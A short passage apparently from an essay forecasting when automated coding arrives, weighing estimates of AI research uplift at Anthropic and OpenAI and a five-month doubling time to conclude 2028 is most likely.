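That leaves a range from about mid-2027 to late 2028. With a doubling time of five months, the gap between 7x and 1.3x moves the date by less than two years. Even Tadepalli, who considers 7x absurd, thinks Anthropic's true uplift is slightly higher than OpenAI's survey implies. On that view, AC would most likely arrive in 2028, unless the gain from AI grows much more slowly than it has so far or the last coding tasks prove unusually hard.
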